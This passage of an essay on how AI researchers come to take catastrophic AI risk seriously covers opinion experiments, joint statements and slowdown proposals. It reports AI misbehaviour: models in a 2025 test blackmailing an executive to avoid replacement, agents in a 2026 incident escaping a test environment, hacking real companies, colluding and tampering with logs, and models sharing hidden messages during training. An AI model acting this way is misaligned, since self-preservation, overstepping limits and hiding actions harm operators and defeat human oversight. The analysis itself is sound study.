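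The exact order is not very reliable. If ratings of one text had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 28 ratings would have a margin of error of about plus or minus half a point. The raters may also have been tired by the time they reached the later texts. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is more likely to be real than the gaps between adjacent texts in the list.

### Experiments on the public

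Hardly anyone has tested whether a text changes researchers' beliefs. Field gave AI experts one of four short readings, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. The larger studies all tested members of the public.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last.

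This method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may have worried people who were even more worried about their children. Nobody checked whether anyone later signed a petition. The researchers were also looking for a theme that would mobilise the public, rather than a way to teach people about a risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. AI researchers probably find it easier to engage with such dangers because they work with the technology every day. But they may be just as prone to the other two tendencies, since even highly educated people who know they underestimate exponential growth continue to do so.

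Talk of extinction doesn't seem to distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about an AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of one, but they still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is useful for advocates to know because some people object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harm.

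AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal American poll that measured beliefs more directly. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If the arguments had no effect and changes were equally likely in either direction, a gap that large would still appear about 6% of the time.

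One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the danger. People's ratings of an argument were therefore a poor guide to whether it persuaded them, which supports the main objection to Gates and Burns's pilot.

In an earlier round of the poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. An advocate who mentions objections, as informing people requires, could therefore leave an audience less worried. But the survey by Kestin and Soares suggests this isn't inevitable. At their Harvard event, Kestin raised objections such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, and the audience's estimates still rose. Soares could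 reply to each objection, whereas the counterarguments in the poll had no replies.

The Harvard survey also measured people's confidence in their estimates. Confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little about the arguments before, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is slightly worrying for advocates who want to inform people, because an hour-long lecture doesn't teach them much.

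### Choosing arguments for truth or for appeal

Results like these tempt advocates to use whatever persuades people. When Gates and Burns published their ranking, one reader was frightened by the suggestion that advocates introduce uncontroversial ideas first and let the implications sink in. A technique that works equally well for true and false conclusions gives the listener no reason to believe the conclusion. A defender replied that he would welcome the same technique from somebody trying to convince him that AI was safe, and that he expected the more truthful arguments to win if both sides used it.

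The defence justifies choosing which text a reader starts with, but not hiding where the advocate thinks the argument leads. Steinhardt's posts are a sensible first reading for a machine-learning researcher, and an advocate who recommends them can add, "I think this ends somewhere much worse than he says here." An advocate who conceals that belief is manipulating the reader, even if every sentence in the posts is true. Advocates can check themselves by asking whether they would be happy to explain their choice of text to the reader. They could happily say "I picked this because the author works in your field", but not "I left out the objections because they make people less worried".

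The same dispute arises over campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues propose winning public support through worries about jobs and children, partly because this could create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They published the strategy, and the worries are real. But someone who joins a campaign about jobs may feel deceived if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

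In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people should state their real concern plainly. He recalls a dinner at which advocates cautiously mentioned that AI might help Iran with nuclear materials, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. He also thinks caution backfires because listeners can tell when a proposal is too modest for the danger the speaker claims to see.

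Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about their book, and five praised it strongly, but people who dislike a book seldom write an endorsement for it. Most people working in AI declined to comment, so what Soares learned about the national security community may not apply to researchers.

One experienced speaker objected to another part of Soares's advice, that people should present their concerns as obvious and sensible. When a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may keep their doubts to themselves. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. His advice allows a speaker to say, "You don't have to agree, but I think this is the most likely way for you to die." It also requires someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to say 5%,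 even if a higher number would get more attention.

Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates don't, but this may be a weak reply. In AI Impacts' poll, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising people's estimates of extinction risk. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%, so some may have found the argument reassuring. Researchers can also respond by naming eminent sceptics such as Yann LeCun.

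### A paper by researchers about automated research

The participants in Gates and Burns's pilot wanted technical material by people who do AI research. The September 2026 paper on automated AI research by Chan and colleagues is a good example. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award for his work on training systems by reward. Its recommendations are for policymakers, but other researchers can check the argument.

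If AI systems did all of the research that improves AI, better software would provide more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But new ideas would also become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a simple model of this in which the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). Here λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work on a problem, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

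In this model, an "intelligence explosion" happens if λ is larger than β, but both values are uncertain. Earlier estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the values were swapped, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, and nine would take about twelve and a half years.

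Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. The estimates come from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. Past gains that researchers credit to better software may partly have come from more chips. The calculation also ignores shortages of chips and data. A sceptical engineer can challenge the estimates on any of these points, and Chan and colleagues call for experiments that would show who is right.

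This makes the paper easier for a researcher to engage with than a general warning. Some readers will still discount it because several of its authors work for AI companies. Nobody has measured whether it changed any researcher's mind.

### What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he was leaving Google. Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and he now thought they were very close to doing so.

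Hinton's reasons were technical. Many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it with the others immediately. In an interview described in an earlier Fortune article (2023), he compared this to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them has learned. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. He also pointed out that a human brain has perhaps a hundred times as many connections as the largest language models then had, yet the models seemed to know far more than any one person. He concluded that they might have a better way of learning.

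Hinton gave these explanations after he had changed his mind, so we should be cautious about them. But he didn't mention an accident or an essay by a safety advocate. He had known for years that people feared superintelligent machines. *The New Yorker* reported in 2015 that he didn't expect such machines before 2070 and doubted that people would control them. In 2023 he changed his mind mainly about when they would arrive.

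Bengio similarly says that ChatGPT convinced him human-level AI might be near. If other researchers respond the same way, an hour spent using the newest AI system on a problem from their own work may persuade them more than another explanation of instrumental convergence. This would work only for people who doubt AI's abilities. Someone who already expects very capable AI, and believes that people will control it, could find the demonstration reassuring.

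Hinton's case also fits the prediction that people near the end of their careers find it easier to accept that their work may have done harm. He said he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Younger engineers who need their salaries can use the same excuse to justify staying in their jobs.

### Laboratory demonstrations and the charge that they are contrived

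To persuade someone who doubts that AI systems would resist their operators, researchers can give a system the chance to do so in a test. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement, although nobody had asked them to protect themselves.

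Critics called the test contrived because the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and had put the compromising secret where the model would find it. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, in which characters usually use such secrets, so the model may have just been continuing the story. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of scheming AI with the attempts to teach language to apes in the 1970s, when enthusiasts read too much into striking anecdotes. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

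An artificial test can still be informative. Car makers drive cars into walls to learn what would happen in a rare accident, though this doesn't measure how often accidents occur. Similarly, the blackmail experiment is good evidence that some models would resort to blackmail in the wrong circumstances, but poor evidence about how often those circumstances arise.

The suspicion that the models were only role-playing is harder to dismiss. One of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that this was probably a test. This counts against the idea that it was knowingly role-playing. But the result isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

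A demonstration will persuade sceptics more if they help design it. In a blackmail experiment, for example, they could ask for a version in which the model has an honest way to object, or in which the emails contain no threat to it, and write down beforehand what they expect. If the model still resorts to blackmail when they predicted it wouldn't, they can't easily attribute the result to the way the scenario was written. Advocates should also write down their predictions, and lower their own estimates of the risk if the model behaves well.

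Misbehaviour outside such tests is not open to that charge, because it occurs without an invented scenario such as an executive with a secret. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Most of this is a nuisance rather than a danger.

### The reaction to OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had left a closed test environment while trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill, and Axios reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents in the tests to work separately, but they ended up working together. This happened during testing, but the companies were real and nobody had planned for the agents to attack them.

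The incident shook some of the people who build these systems. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Both had signed the employees' petition that appeared a week after the disclosure.

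None of them is a clear example of a sceptic who changed their mind. Altman had warned about superhuman AI as early as 2015, and Gao had worked on alignment for years. In their cases, the incident probably made an existing belief feel more urgent. This can still matter a lot, since many researchers accept that there is some risk but don't act on it.

The incident's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events that year. Axios traces the change of mood to several events. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had overlooked for almost two decades. In June it published its figures on automated research and called for a way to pause AI development. Researchers who read all three announcements could not easily say how much each had affected them, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same researchers before and after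 July.

Some experts drew a calmer conclusion. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said that someone gave it a task and it cheated. This is a fair description, but it reassures only people who were afraid of a machine that hates its makers. The argument for instrumental convergence describes an AI system that does whatever its task seems to require, including breaking into a company.

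The best evidence that the Hugging Face incident persuaded anyone comes from focus groups with the American public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which people turned a dial to rate a message as they listened. In late July the message cited warnings about catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident. They report a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

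Engagious doesn't give numbers for the effect, and the incident wasn't the only change to the message. The second version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. No comparison group heard the new message without the incident, and the August participants may have differed from those in July. The finding is plausible, but a proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear one version or the other.

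Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed it more than three weeks earlier. Even dramatic events reach many people only if somebody explains them. AI researchers surely heard about this one sooner, but a robotics professor may have read only the headline.

### Incidents compared with arguments

How much an incident should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. If she thinks the July incident was twice as likely if that is true as if it is false, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If she thinks careless security would have produced the same incident either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. Two people can therefore reasonably react differently to the same incident.

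Arguments help determine which reaction is reasonable. Someone who had heard that a system might break rules to complete a harmless task could recognise the July incident as an example, while someone who had only heard that machines might come to hate us would see a failed prediction. So an advocate who explains the theory in advance, including what it does and doesn't predict, makes later evidence more useful to everyone, including sceptics if the predicted incidents never happen.

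Incidents have an advantage with people who distrust long chains of reasoning, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. The agents left their test environment without permission, so nobody now has to speculate about whether an AI system would do that. Their behaviour did not settle the other steps in the reasoning, because they did not try to take over anything and people stopped them.

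Incidents can also teach too narrow a lesson. A company that discovers a hole in a test environment will fix it, and its engineers may then consider the matter closed. That is enough if the hole was the whole problem, but if the agents were pursuing a score by any available means, the fix will work only until a more capable system finds another way through. The cause isn't obvious from the incident itself, so engineers still need arguments to decide what to fix.

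Incidents therefore seem to be better than arguments at making people care, though people seem to learn what to care about more from arguments. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mostly of focus groups, the memories of a few famous scientists, and small experiments that compared arguments only with one another. Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers to read either an account of a real incident or an equally long argument, then asked about their views a month later. Such a study would be cheap and would answer the question far better than anything published so far.

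### Why waiting for incidents is a poor plan

Accidents don't arrive in order of severity, so a catastrophe could come before any "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everyone but mild enough to survive. This is one flaw in some people's view that advocates might as well wait for a warning shot. Suppose each serious incident has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe, and the field needs three milder ones before it acts. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the third milder incident is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The 10% is invented, but any plan that relies on several warnings carries this kind of risk.

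Precautions also take time. According to Chan and colleagues, new laws, institutions and physical defences may need years of preparation, so people who start only after extremely advanced AI arrives will be too late. Automated research would make the delay more harmful. If AI progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a six-month inquiry as it now does in five years, and the inquiry's report would describe systems that nobody used any more.

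More dangerous systems will not necessarily cause more visible accidents. The agents in July tried to tamper with the records of what they had done and failed to hide it, but a more capable system might succeed. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. A year without visible incidents could then mean that companies had fixed the problem or that they had stopped noticing it, and people waiting for an incident would take either as good news.

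Researchers can prepare for the next incident by writing down now which events would change their minds and what they would do in response, such as supporting a pause or moving to safety research. A team that has already agreed to stop a project after a second escape from a test environment will have less to argue about when one happens. Without that agreement, the team will have to interpret the event with a deadline approaching and their employer's reputation at stake.

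## Joint statements by researchers

A team can agree in advance how to respond to an incident only if its members know that they share a worry, and at work they often don't know this. An engineer who is afraid of what her company is building, and never hears a colleague mention it, may conclude that she is alone, and her colleagues may conclude the same from her silence. One academic told Field and colleagues that raising automated AI research at a university invited ridicule, but that academic may have worked beside several people who wanted to raise it. A signed public statement can correct this mistake by showing researchers that others share their worry, even if it teaches readers nothing new about AI.

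### How a list of names can change what people do

Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Whether people speak up can depend on what they know about one another. Suppose ten colleagues are all worried about a project. Each will object at a staff meeting only if she expects at least four others to join her, because a manager can dismiss one objector but not five. If each wrongly guesses that only two of the others are worried, all ten will stay silent, although five objectors would have been enough.

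Now someone runs an anonymous survey and privately tells each of the ten that all of them are worried. The next meeting may be just as quiet, because Ana, one of the ten, doesn't know that the others have heard the result. For all she knows, they still think they are nearly alone and will keep quiet, so she does too. If the result instead goes to all ten in a single email with every recipient visible, Ana knows that the others know, and she can reasonably expect at least four of them to speak.

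Ana still can't be certain that the others will speak up, because if everyone expects silence even after the email, everyone will stay silent. An organiser can solve this by privately asking each person to sign a letter and promising to publish it only if at least five sign. Anyone who signs will then appear beside at least four others or not at all. This meets Ana's condition whatever her colleagues do, so she and the other nine can sign.

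People also differ in how many others must speak out before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that tiny differences in these thresholds can decide what a group does. Suppose that in an office of ten, one person will speak alone, another needs one person to go first, another needs two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up speaking, because each brings in the next. But if the person who needed one other now needs two, only the first person speaks, even though opinions in the office are almost the same. So when an engineer resigns in protest and nobody follows, outsiders learn very little about how many colleagues agreed.

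Publishing names can also discourage people. If only three of the ten sign, anyone who was waiting for four signatures learns that there are too few and keeps waiting. Common knowledge of a shared fear also doesn't change what people gain by carrying on. It helps in Grace's mixed game, where each side does best by copying the other, but not in an ordinary arms race, where each side does better by building regardless of what its rival does. In the mixed game, a side that knows its rival is frightened has some reason to expect restraint.

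### The statements of 2015, 2023 and 2025

AI researchers signed four well-known statements about advanced AI before 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the one on extinction, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised the other three.

| Statement | Request | Signatories | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, research priorities | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Thousands, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and DeepMind's founders | Elon Musk paid for a programme of research grants |
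| March 2023, pause | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | No company paused |
| May 2023, extinction risk | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November |
| October 2025, superintelligence | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio and many public figures | No government imposed a ban |

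The 2015 letter was mild enough for people who now disagree to sign it together. The signatories included LeCun and Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because he found its questions too gloomy. Within days Musk gave $10 million, and that summer the Future of Life Institute awarded 37 research teams about $7 million in grants. Musk had just attended the conference that produced the letter, so he might have given the money anyway. The signatures were probably more useful to doctoral students who wanted to work on safety, because they could now show a sceptical supervisor that the leaders of the field thought it worth doing.

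The March 2023 letter made a specific and demanding request, which the companies ignored. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company. The organisers also published names before checking them, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed. Fake names especially damage this kind of statement, because readers learn nothing about their colleagues from a list they can't trust.

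In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the idea of a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could explain what they would do with the extra time. The models of the day could barely act as agents, so he compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A supporter of the pause could reply that laws and inspectors take years to prepare, and governments could have used the time even if safety researchers couldn't.

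The one-sentence statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It's hard to know how much it contributed to the British summit, since the prime minister had met the heads of the leading AI companies a week earlier. But the statement made it much harder for sceptics to tell a worried engineer that no serious person in the industry talked about extinction.

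Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed that sentence, but not the letter calling for companies to pause or the one calling for governments to ban superintelligence. This suggests that a demanding request puts off company leaders more than a frightening description of the danger does, but four statements by different organisers over ten years are a small sample.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" requested

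Everyone who signed the statement of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, worked at a company that builds frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* argues that companies may soon automate AI research, that capabilities might then outrun human control, and that society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools", but it does not ask anybody to slow down yet.

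They also didn't say what the tools would be. A governance tool might be an agreement about when companies must hold a model back, and a technical tool would help each side check that the others were keeping to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example of relevant research in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. If a company reports enough detail, someone else can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the company's work and check whether it matched what the company had declared.

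The signatories had practical reasons to turn to a government. Rival companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed. The companies also want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules, according to experts cited in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

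### Who signed, and how many did not

The list had 1,134 names on the evening it appeared and 1,224 a day later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 by 2 August, so about 86% of those signatories had signed by the first evening. If many employees had been waiting to see who else would sign, we might have expected more new signatures once they could read the list. Perhaps the organisers had already approached most of the people willing to sign, or perhaps those who were still unsure needed more than a list of names to persuade them.

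Andrew Trask, who founded the non-profit OpenMined, estimated what share of each company's employees had signed. On 28 July, he searched the statement's website for each company's name and divided the total by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

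On average, a department of thirty would have had about three signatories at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one for every two such departments at DeepMind. Someone who needs four colleagues to speak first would rarely have found that many in their own department. These figures are rough. The LinkedIn headcounts include people in sales and recruitment, who had less reason to sign a statement about research. If a third of OpenAI's staff did technical work and all its signatories came from that third, 10% of the technical staff signed. The Google figure is probably too high, since Google employs far more than 10,219 people and that number seems to cover only DeepMind.

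The list was strongest in its senior signatories, who included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noticed one obvious absence, Musk's company. A junior engineer who hesitates to mention catastrophe at work may learn more from her chief scientist's signature than from fifty strangers' signatures, because the chief scientist affects what she can safely say.

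But support from company leaders also makes each signature weaker evidence of private worry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape its language. Employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers, whereas those who signed the letter on military use earlier in the year were trying to hold their employers to a position. Anthropic's share may be the highest because the company attracts worried people or because its chief executive's signature made signing easy, and the count doesn't show which.

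### The wording, and Nate Soares's objections

Mowshowitz identifies three choices that made the statement easier to sign: it called for preparation rather than a slowdown, it used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had said "pause" or "stop", and it did not spell out that AI might kill everyone. People with very different beliefs could therefore sign it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". A political analyst who had spoken to many of the signatories told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

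Nate Soares reviewed the text clause by clause and judged it decent "by the standards of 2024", but thought it still played down the danger. He thought the opening, which says that a better future "is not guaranteed", was an odd way to describe a technology that experts think may destroy civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could dramatically improve commutes.

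He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because members of the public may think of models that break out of test environments, while the signatories may mean machines that replace humanity. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would be any use against an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control, since even people who are unsure could agree to the word "may".

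Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He too was disappointed by the opening and preferred Soares's sentence. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories, so he supported leaving it out. He defended the ambiguity as deliberate and correct. On security and oversight, he argued that it is easier to get people to accept that a precaution is necessary and show them later that it isn't sufficient. He thought no other wording could have said more without losing important names.

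Nobody tested that claim by offering employees a blunter version. The May 2023 statement is some evidence against it, because the leaders of three frontier companies signed a sentence containing the word "extinction". But it did not require them to do anything, and the people who drafted the 2026 text may have feared that combining a blunt warning with a practical request would be too much.

The statement's vagueness also limited what readers could learn from the list of signatories. They know that over 1,300 insiders think the world should be able to slow AI down, but not how many of them expect a slowdown to be necessary or how many fear extinction. An engineer who is privately terrified may still wonder whether a colleague who signed is terrified too or merely prudent. The 76 personal comments on the statement's website help, but they cover only about one signatory in seventeen.

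### Amodei's call for a slowdown and his proposals

On 12 September, less than seven weeks after the statement, Amodei went further than it had and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, roughly the access of an employee so that others could verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

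Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Musk, who rents a great deal of computing capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Hassabis also agreed. None of them would have had to act alone, and each had known since July that senior people at rival companies wanted the option to slow down. We would expect these responses if common knowledge matters, but also if the executives didn't want to look reckless while everyone was watching.

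The American government's response was mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with recommending similar steps on evaluators to the whole industry and setting up a hotline through which America and China can report incidents. The hotline is a modest version of the international effort the signatories had requested. But Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies and had begun to see them as a political liability. Before the government responded, two readers of Mowshowitz's post had disagreed about whether the letter would influence policy. One expected it to have as little influence as the letters physicists wrote about nuclear weapons. He or she thought open letters work when employees press their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get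 Altman reinstated. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters give officials cover to act on a subject they know they don't understand.

At the end of November Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. He still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". In outline, the law would require the following:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents
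- government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models
- outside evaluators work inside every frontier company
- a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next ones
- the government can block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities

The waiting period is the most original part. A company could finish a powerful model and study it, but could not use it to help develop its successor until people had some time to look for faults. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

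### How much a six-week delay achieves

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

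Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When training begins in January, the researchers will have six more weeks of ideas to put into the model, and the resulting improvements will make up for most of the lost time.

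Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay can use up a good part of a company's lead without making much difference to the world. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic said it wanted from the delay. If the company uses the time to stop someone from stealing the model, it may prevent a disaster without postponing anything.

Waiting before using each new model to develop its successor should have a larger effect because the delays add up. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later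 with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. If the model is roughly right, the proposal would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September.

Lifland has a deeper disagreement with Amodei. He thinks people will need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and that America's lead over China is much too short to give them that time. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the November essay gives little attention to other countries, although the July signatories had asked for an international effort.

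### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage, for example by supporting requirements that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks criticised Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. In September, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had similarly accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

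The suspicion is reasonable. Audits and resident evaluators are a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue than for one with fifty employees, and a speed limit that binds everyone would tend to keep the leader ahead. Other companies see their interests differently. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Microsoft organised a letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download, and Nvidia, Amazon and more than 200 other companies signed it. They warned that relying on a few closed models concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign, while OpenAI eventually backed both letters.

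Other details of the plan don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking a comfortable arrangement would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also apply to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, that wouldn't settle whether a 60-day wait is a good idea, but it would be a reason to let people with no stake in Anthropic write the details.

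### Separating the statement from the incident

The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, but the organisers had probably begun work on it earlier. The text doesn't mention the incident. It argues from automated research, as Anthropic had done on 4 June when it called for a way to pause. Seven days would also have been a short time to agree on a text that rival companies could endorse and collect more than a thousand names. The incident may still have brought in many of the signatures.

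The incident is more likely than the statement to have caused what came later. Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to faster progress since the summer and to the break-in itself. He mentioned the statement only as a link behind the phrase "pacing the frontier", and it is unlikely to have changed his mind because he had already signed it. Neither OpenAI's pause in training after the incident nor its decision in August to slow development of its Astra model depended on the statement. Berkowitz attributes the Astra decision to cybersecurity concerns. More bad news also came out between the incident and Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the alarm in August when people learned that OpenAI's models had for months shared what amounted to a message board during training, which the company noticed only after the break-in. An Anthropic employee then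 resigned with a public warning a few days before the essay.

The break-in persuaded Mowshowitz that OpenAI might need to halt and fix its models, which he would previously have considered premature. The statement made him more hopeful, because he hadn't known that so many insiders would sign one like it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, also became more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the statement.

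The organisers could settle part of the question by publishing the date on which each person signed. If most people signed before 21 July, they were already worried, and the incident mainly drew public attention to their concern. If most signed in the week after, the incident prompted many of them to sign.

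## What a researcher inside an AI company can do

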